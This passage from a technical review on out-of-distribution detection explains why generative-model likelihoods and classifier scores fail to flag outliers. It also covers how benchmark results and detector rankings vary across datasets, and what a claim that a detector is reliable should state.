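*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) found that generative models could give outliers a higher likelihood than ID data, even though they seem better suited to detection than classifiers because they estimate the density of inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, which maps images to simple random noise by an invertible function and can therefore compute their density exactly. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

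| Training data | Training images | New images of the same kind | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value between new CIFAR-10 images and house numbers amounts to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flags low likelihood would do worse than chance here. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 also gave house numbers a higher likelihood. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

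Nalisnick and colleagues analyse a simplified flow that stretches all inputs equally, and trace the likelihood gap between two datasets to their means and variances and the curvature of the model's density. Suppose a model's density is standard normal in every feature. Outliers with the same mean but half the standard deviation lie closer to the centre, so the model assigns them higher density than the training data. Swapping the datasets reverses the effect, which fits the asymmetry in the experiments.

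### Typical sets

A follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), argues that a detector should check whether an input lies in the typical set, the region where samples actually fall, rather than whether its density is high. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 features, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie 53 to 58 units away because there is so little volume near the centre. Images of house numbers might similarly have a high density but lie outside the typical set of CIFAR-10. The paper therefore proposes flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. It also reports that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models.

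*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that the choice of typical set is arbitrary. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The typical sequences have about 75 heads, although the single most probable sequence is all heads. If we replaced one typical sequence in the set with the all-heads sequence, the set would be the same size and slightly more probable, but it would exclude a sequence that nobody would call unusual.

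Li and colleagues make a related point about the centre of a normal distribution. It is atypical if we measure an input's distance from the centre, but typical if we measure the average of the input's features, which is close to zero for nearly all samples.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the explanation requires images of house numbers to lie within the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, which would make perfect detection impossible. This objection is less persuasive because the unavoidable error can be tiny. In the example with 3,072 features, a detector that flags everything within 50 units of the centre would wrongly flag fewer than one ID input in a billion.

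### Small errors in the wrong place

Zhang and colleagues think it more plausible that CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers do not overlap, and that the models estimate the density badly outside the ID data. They show that even a very small overall error can make outliers score higher than ID inputs. Suppose ID inputs are uniform over a million points and outliers lie at 10,000 other points. A model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the outliers and the other 99% evenly over the ID points. Each outlier then has a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 of each ID point, so likelihood ranks every outlier above every ID input.

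The average log-likelihood of ID data falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, and 99% of the model's samples are still valid. With 100 outlier points, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, so only one sample in 10,000 is an outlier. A developer could easily overlook this error. The explanation works only if outliers occupy much less volume than ID inputs, which is plausible for house numbers because there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

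Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn generic image transformations and correlations between neighbouring pixels instead of what the images show. In a smooth image, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, whatever the subject, which could explain why the estimation errors give house numbers high likelihoods. This account is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' argument because it describes where those errors come from.

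Two results suggest that the training method is at least partly responsible. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models do give these outliers a lower likelihood, although its experiments show that the models' density estimates for them can be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ model with an added penalty on the density of outliers, and the model could still assign high likelihood to ID data. This type of model can therefore fit ID data while giving outliers low density, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training does not find such a solution. Neither result settles whether the typical-set explanation is correct, because the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs is unknown.

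The problem persists with newer generative models. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its denoising error as the score. The score detected wildlife photographs reasonably well but failed badly on textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on the texture dataset.

### When a worse model detects better

Even a perfect density model may not give the best score if the supports of the in-distribution data and the outliers overlap. How well it detects outliers then depends on the outliers themselves and on the coordinates used to measure density. If the supports are disjoint, the model does give the best score, because every outlier has a density of zero.

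In an example from Li and colleagues, in-distribution (ID) inputs follow a standard normal distribution and outliers follow a normal distribution with mean 2. Scoring inputs by their true ID density gives an AUC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the ID mean far below 0 ranks smaller inputs as more likely to be ID, which raises the AUC to 0.92, the highest possible.

With images, too, a less accurate density model can detect outliers better than the exact density. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true in-distribution, so that they knew the exact density, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from it. With photographs of celebrities as outliers, the exact density had an AUC of 0.96 and the second model had an AUC of 0.98.

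A density score can also do no better than chance on outliers that are easy to detect another way. Suppose ID inputs follow a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, and the outliers have the same distribution of distances from the centre but all lie on one diagonal line through it. Density depends only on distance from the centre, so it has the same distribution for both groups and the AUC is 0.5. A detector that flags every point on the line makes no errors, since an ID input falls on it with probability zero.

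In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik favour density ratios, as Le Lan and Dinh do, and see them as a principled approach rather than just a fix for bad density estimates.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues extend this criticism to detectors built on classifiers. Feature distances measure whether the network's features for an input are unusual, and logits measure the classifier's confidence in a class. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, so Li and colleagues argue that a better formula cannot fix these methods.

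Their experiments separate several causes of failure:

- **Missing features.** A network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.54 for dogs.
- **Irrelevant features.** Selecting feature directions with the help of outlier examples, as in the ImageNet test described earlier, raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. A developer without those outliers cannot make this selection.
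- **Uncertain ID inputs.** Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from outliers with an AUC of only about 0.6.
- **Confident outliers.** ImageNet classifiers were as confident about striped textures as about ID images, which left logit-based scores close to chance.

Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three outlier datasets, the softmax score missed 66.5% of outliers on average at a 5% false-alarm rate. One of the strongest classifiers, a large network pretrained on internet-scale data, still missed 56% of the outliers in ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of classes outside ImageNet's standard 1,000. Using its largest logit instead of the softmax score reduced this to 45%.

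Combining feature and logit scores helped on some datasets but not on others. Another approach measures uncertainty about the network's parameters, for example with an ensemble of networks. This uncertainty shrinks as in-distribution data accumulate, even though the number of outliers does not fall. In a test with three classes, detection became worse as the training set grew.

A better fit to the ID features did not help either. Li and colleagues started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its estimated covariance with one that has the same variance in every direction. The model's fit to ID data worsened at each step, but its AUC on ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

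One study trained a linear classifier on both ID data and outliers to estimate the best result that any score could achieve with given features. Even with features from the largest network, the classifier's AUC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%. The study describes the remaining error as irreducible, but a linear classifier cannot establish that, since a curved boundary might separate the same features better.

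### The best reply

The experiments show real failures, but the objection applies to every detector trained only on ID data. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The impossibility theorems imply that ID data do not determine this probability, so any detector trained only on ID data has to use a substitute for it. The substitute's usefulness depends on how well it works for the outliers a developer expects.

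Better features can improve outlier detection. A network trained only to tell cats from trucks need not learn to distinguish cats from dogs, but one pretrained on many kinds of image may already do so. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining generally helps, though progress on difficult outliers is slow. Some of the gain can also be misleading. Detection of ImageNet-OOD outliers improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which those outliers come.

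Seleznova and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers with similar architectures and ID accuracy, one with general pretraining and one without. Methods that look for regular structure in ID data, such as the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, tended to do best with pretrained networks. Methods that look for abnormal behaviour, such as the energy score, were more competitive without pretraining. So a detector's failure on one network does not show that its approach is wrong for all networks.

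The GradPCA detector computes the gradient of the largest logit with respect to the network's parameters. For in-distribution (ID) inputs, these gradients lie close to a low-dimensional subspace spanned by the average gradient of each class, so the detector flags an input if too little of its gradient lies in that subspace. The accompanying theory makes it possible to certify that some inputs are outside the ID support, but not that an accepted input is ID.

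Some reported failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a near-OOD benchmark whose outliers included a class from the training data. Removing that class raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still describes its results as consistent with Li and colleagues' criticism, which rests on other benchmarks.

### What the theorems about softmax and energy scores prove

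Fang and colleagues present some of their theorems as support for the softmax, temperature-scaled and energy scores. One theorem covers all domains in which ID data and outliers do not overlap. It states that detection with these scores is learnable for some network architecture if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Once an architecture is large enough, larger ones work too.

If there are finitely many possible inputs, a large enough network can put the score above or below the threshold for each input independently. A learner can then accept exactly the inputs in its training sample, as in the earlier example with serial numbers. One sample size is enough for every domain because the number of possible inputs is fixed. The argument works for any score that a network can adjust this freely, so it is not a reason to prefer softmax or energy.

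The number of possible CIFAR-sized images is finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ of them, so memorising them one by one would take an impossible amount of data. Detection is not learnable for continuous inputs, by the same theorem.

The theorem also does not imply that ordinary training will find a network that detects outliers. A cat-and-dog classifier could give the correct class a logit of 4 and the other class 0 for every training photograph, and give both classes equal logits for everything else. Its largest softmax share would be 0.98 on the training photographs and 0.5 on a horse, so it would detect the horse. Another network could give the same logits to the training photographs but 4 and 0 to the horse, and so miss it. Both networks have the same training loss, so the loss alone cannot determine which one training finds.

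Fang and colleagues' remark about nearest neighbours is closer to practice because it concerns a specific procedure. They state that a nearest-neighbour detector is consistent for far-OOD detection when the input space is compact and the ID classes are learnable. The detector needs a gap between ID data and outliers in the space where it measures distance. If it uses learned features, a clear gap between the original images is not enough, because a network can give different images nearly the same features, as happened with the dogs and cats.

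## What do benchmark results say about outliers not yet seen?

No theorem gives a useful bound on how often the neural-network detectors in use miss outliers, so developers rely on benchmarks. A benchmark pairs one ID dataset with a handful of outlier datasets. OpenOOD, a widely used suite, pairs ImageNet with two near-OOD datasets (SSB-hard and NINCO) and three far-OOD ones (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). Testers score held-out ID images and the outliers with a detector, then report the AUC and the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Papers usually call this miss rate FPR95 because they count an accepted outlier as a false positive.

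### What an average over five datasets covers

A detector can have a high average on these datasets and still miss many other outliers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% margin of error below four percentage points for the miss rate on a dataset of 655 images. That margin applies to further images from the same source. Collecting more of those images would shrink the margin but would not add any new kind of outlier.

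Suppose the five datasets were a random sample of all the kinds of outlier a detector will meet, and the detector did well on all five. At 95% confidence, it could still fail on up to 45% of kinds, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% would require doing well on all of 59 datasets. Researchers pick datasets that are public and share no classes with the ID data, so real benchmarks are not random samples.

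### Current results

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, an image classifier with 91.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives the best result for each outlier dataset.

| Outliers | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants (far) | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Textures (far) | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO (near) | 16.9% | 0.967 |
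| SSB-hard (near) | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because picking the best of 21 detectors for each dataset requires access to the test outliers. Some errors in the datasets have the opposite effect and make detectors look worse than they are. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, found ImageNet objects in the standard outlier datasets, and a detector that correctly accepts such an image is counted as having missed an outlier. On a combination of 11 cleaned datasets, the best miss rate is 12.2%.

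Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb labeled as an electric ray. People had accepted each image as an example of an ImageNet class, so these images are harder to detect than most near-OOD images.

Detectors built on vision-language models such as CLIP need only a list of ID class names, and flag an image that matches none of them well. With the best scoring methods of this type, detectors missed 78% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k outliers on average across eight such models. Some detectors also compare the image with names of things outside the ID classes. The average miss rate was 75% with names from a dictionary, and 59% with close relatives of each ID class generated by a large language model. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the outliers' true names, it fell to 14%. The models can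 therefore recognise most of these outliers, but in practice the detectors lack the outliers' names.

Results are much better on the traditional far-OOD datasets than on near-OOD data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a vision-language detector had an average AUC of 0.974 on four far-OOD datasets, compared with 0.820 on near-OOD data.

Text detectors vary as much. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested a small language model with 160 million parameters, using its training text as ID data. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, had an AUC of 0.99 for Twitter posts but 0.48 for a dataset of reports. The paper's own method raised the average AUC over five sources from 0.78 to 0.87, but its AUC for the reports was only 0.68.

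### Outliers that a model may already know

Large pretrained models complicate these tests because their training data may contain the supposed outliers. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) points out that this can distort results by helping or hurting detection. A model may recognise an outlier because it learned that category in pretraining, or it may mistake the outlier for an ID class because of features it learned there. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) found the harmful effect in CLIP, which detected familiar kinds of outliers much less reliably than networks pretrained on labeled images did.

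The 2025 survey recommends testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs. *SABRE* (2026) tested five image encoders on tissue images. Detectors based on confidence or on matching class names, which scored highest on natural photographs, fell below chance on tissue, while density-based detectors such as the Mahalanobis distance remained effective. Familiar outliers may have inflated the earlier scores, but tissue is also unfamiliar as ID data, so the models may represent the ID classes badly too. Separating the two effects would require pretraining the same model with and without the outlier categories.

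### Do rankings carry over?

A developer could at least choose a detector from published results if one were best everywhere. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) tests seven detectors with 17 ID datasets and three vision-language models. The table gives miss rates for four of the detectors with CLIP. Each ID dataset has its own set of outliers.

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
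|---|---|---|---|
| Class names plus dictionary names | 46% | 89% | 69% |
| Softmax share over class names | 60% | 82% | 31% |
| Largest similarity to a class name | 73% | 62% | 24% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97% | 38% | 0.2% |

The ImageNet ranking is exactly reversed on the other two datasets. Each of the seven detectors missed over 80% of outliers for at least one in-distribution dataset. Changing only the vision-language model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 settings. De la Jara and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by flagging an input if any of three scores was unusual. For five detectors, the spread in average miss rates shrank from 30 percentage points to 3, but on tasks the researchers had also used to develop the method.

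Detectors for ordinary classifiers show similar reversals. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 established methods. Nearest neighbours came first with CIFAR-10 as ID data but eleventh with ImageNet. ASH, which prunes and rescales a network's activations, came last with CIFAR-10 and first with ImageNet.

The ranking of detection methods can change with the classifier's architecture even when the datasets stay the same. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) tested 42 ImageNet classifiers and reports that nearest neighbours had a higher AUC than the softmax score on ConvNeXt-L (0.86 against 0.81) but a lower one on EVA02-B (0.75 against 0.82).

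*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight outlier datasets, using 56 versions of ResNet-50 that shared the same ID data and differed only in training recipe. The type of outlier explained 34% of the variance in AUC. The particular combination of recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than recipe or detector did alone. Average AUC rose with classification accuracy up to the standard recipe's 76%, then fell slightly, so better classifiers were not reliably better at detection.

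*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) looked for a pattern in these changes by comparing 22 scores across four ID datasets, two architectures and three training methods. With a convolutional network, scores based on logits did best on near-OOD data, and scores based on feature geometry improved as outliers became more distant. With a fine-tuned vision transformer, most of the best scores measured how badly a low-dimensional model of the ID features reconstructs an input.

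They then measured eight geometric properties of a classifier on ID data and used them to predict a shortlist of about eight good detectors. For a convolutional architecture that the predictor had not been trained on, the best detector on the shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best of all 22 than the strongest fixed choice did. But finding the best detector on the shortlist still requires outliers. For ImageNet classifiers and vision transformers, the shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same length.

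### When outliers are rare

Even a detector that works as well in use as on its benchmark can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and the detector catches 95% of outliers with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 outliers and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct, compared with 95% on a benchmark with equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers.

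A flagged input is still about 19 times as likely to be an outlier as an input chosen at random, which may be enough if checking takes little effort. For half the flagged inputs to be outliers at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.095%. Neither the AUC nor the miss rate at 5% false alarms shows how a detector performs at a rate that low. For example, if ID scores are standard normal and outlier scores are normal with mean 3.29 and standard deviation 1, the AUC is 0.99 and the detector catches 95% of outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it catches 58% of outliers, and 37% of the inputs it flags are outliers.

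### Why scores can be good despite the theorems

The impossibility theorems concern the worst domain in a large space, so success on a few benchmarks does not contradict them. That success has several possible explanations, and more than one may be right. The explanations predict different results in further tests.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark outliers are well separated from ID data | Move to outliers that are closer to the ID data | Misses rise as the gap narrows |
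| Detection is non-uniformly learnable | Add ID data in several fixed domains | Errors approach the minimum in each, at different sample sizes |
| Typical outliers are easier than the worst ones | Sample new kinds of outlier at random from actual use | The average stays good although some kinds defeat the detector |
| Developers tuned the detector on similar outliers | Leave whole outlier datasets out of development | Results fall on the omitted datasets |

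The difference between far-OOD and near-OOD results supports the separation account. Benchmark builders also remove much of the overlap that the theorems depend on. To make Fi-ImageNet-1k, annotators examined 2,597 images and discarded 980 because they could not settle on a label. But separation alone is not enough to learn a good detector. The best vision-language model missed only 6% of the outliers when given their true names, so a good detector existed, but no detector missed fewer than 51% without those names. As in the example with ten possible outlier points, ID data do not determine which detector to choose.

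Benchmarks provide little evidence about non-uniform learnability because they normally use one fixed training set. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that far-OOD detection with a known gap is non-uniformly learnable, but their learner checks whether it has enough data, which common detectors don't do. A falling error curve would also be weak evidence, since error would fall under uniform learnability too. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to find domains of the same type that need ever larger samples.

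It is also hard to judge from existing benchmarks whether typical outliers are easier to detect than the worst ones. The failures found by De la Jara and colleagues show that a good average can hide very bad results on some datasets, but those datasets were not drawn at random from the inputs of a deployed system.

The effect of tuning is easier to measure. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors on some images from an outlier dataset and tested them on other images from it. They also fitted detectors on the benchmark's other outlier datasets instead and repeated the test. The table gives average AUCs over 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

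| What the developer fits | ImageNet, same outlier dataset | ImageNet, new outlier dataset | CIFAR-100, same outlier dataset | CIFAR-100, new outlier dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 13 weights on summaries of the features | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| A linear detector on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear detector looks excellent on familiar outliers but does worse on new ones than a score with nothing fitted. The cause is partly geometric. Let Δ be the displacement of the new outliers' average features from the ID average, in units that account for the spread of the features. A linear detector that points along Δ separates the two averages by ‖Δ‖. If it instead points along the average displacement of the outliers used for fitting, at an angle θ to Δ, the separation is ‖Δ‖·cos θ, so it loses

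‖Δ‖·(1 − cos θ).

Cos θ averaged 0.42, a 58% loss of separation, for detectors that could identify which ID class an outlier resembled, compared with 0.91 for detectors given only how close the classes were, without their identities. The formula for this loss assumes that ID data and outliers have the same covariance, but its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the measured losses.

Tuning of this kind cannot explain every good score. Lee and Kang chose a single constant using OpenOOD's separate validation outliers, as many papers do, and the results were no better than with a constant chosen without the target dataset. Researchers also keep the methods that do well on standard tests, which could be a subtler form of tuning. Krumpl and colleagues found that several detectors, including ASH, worked best or nearly best with the standard ResNet-50, on which their designers had probably developed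 them.

### What a reliability claim should state

A benchmark result is useful to a developer who can tell how far it extends. A claim that a detector is reliable should therefore specify:

- which outliers it covers, and what share of inputs they are expected to make up,
- the assumption that connects the tested outliers to any others,
- the data used, including pretraining data and any outliers that helped to choose or tune the detector, and
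- which error it limits, at what threshold and with what confidence.

With EVA02-L, a version of the Mahalanobis detector missed 16.9% of NINCO's outliers when it flagged 5% of ImageNet validation images. Testers chose this version from 21 detectors using those same outliers. The figure applies to new photographs of NINCO's classes only if people take and select them in a similar way. For other classes, the developer needs either new tests or a reason to think that those classes are no harder to detect.
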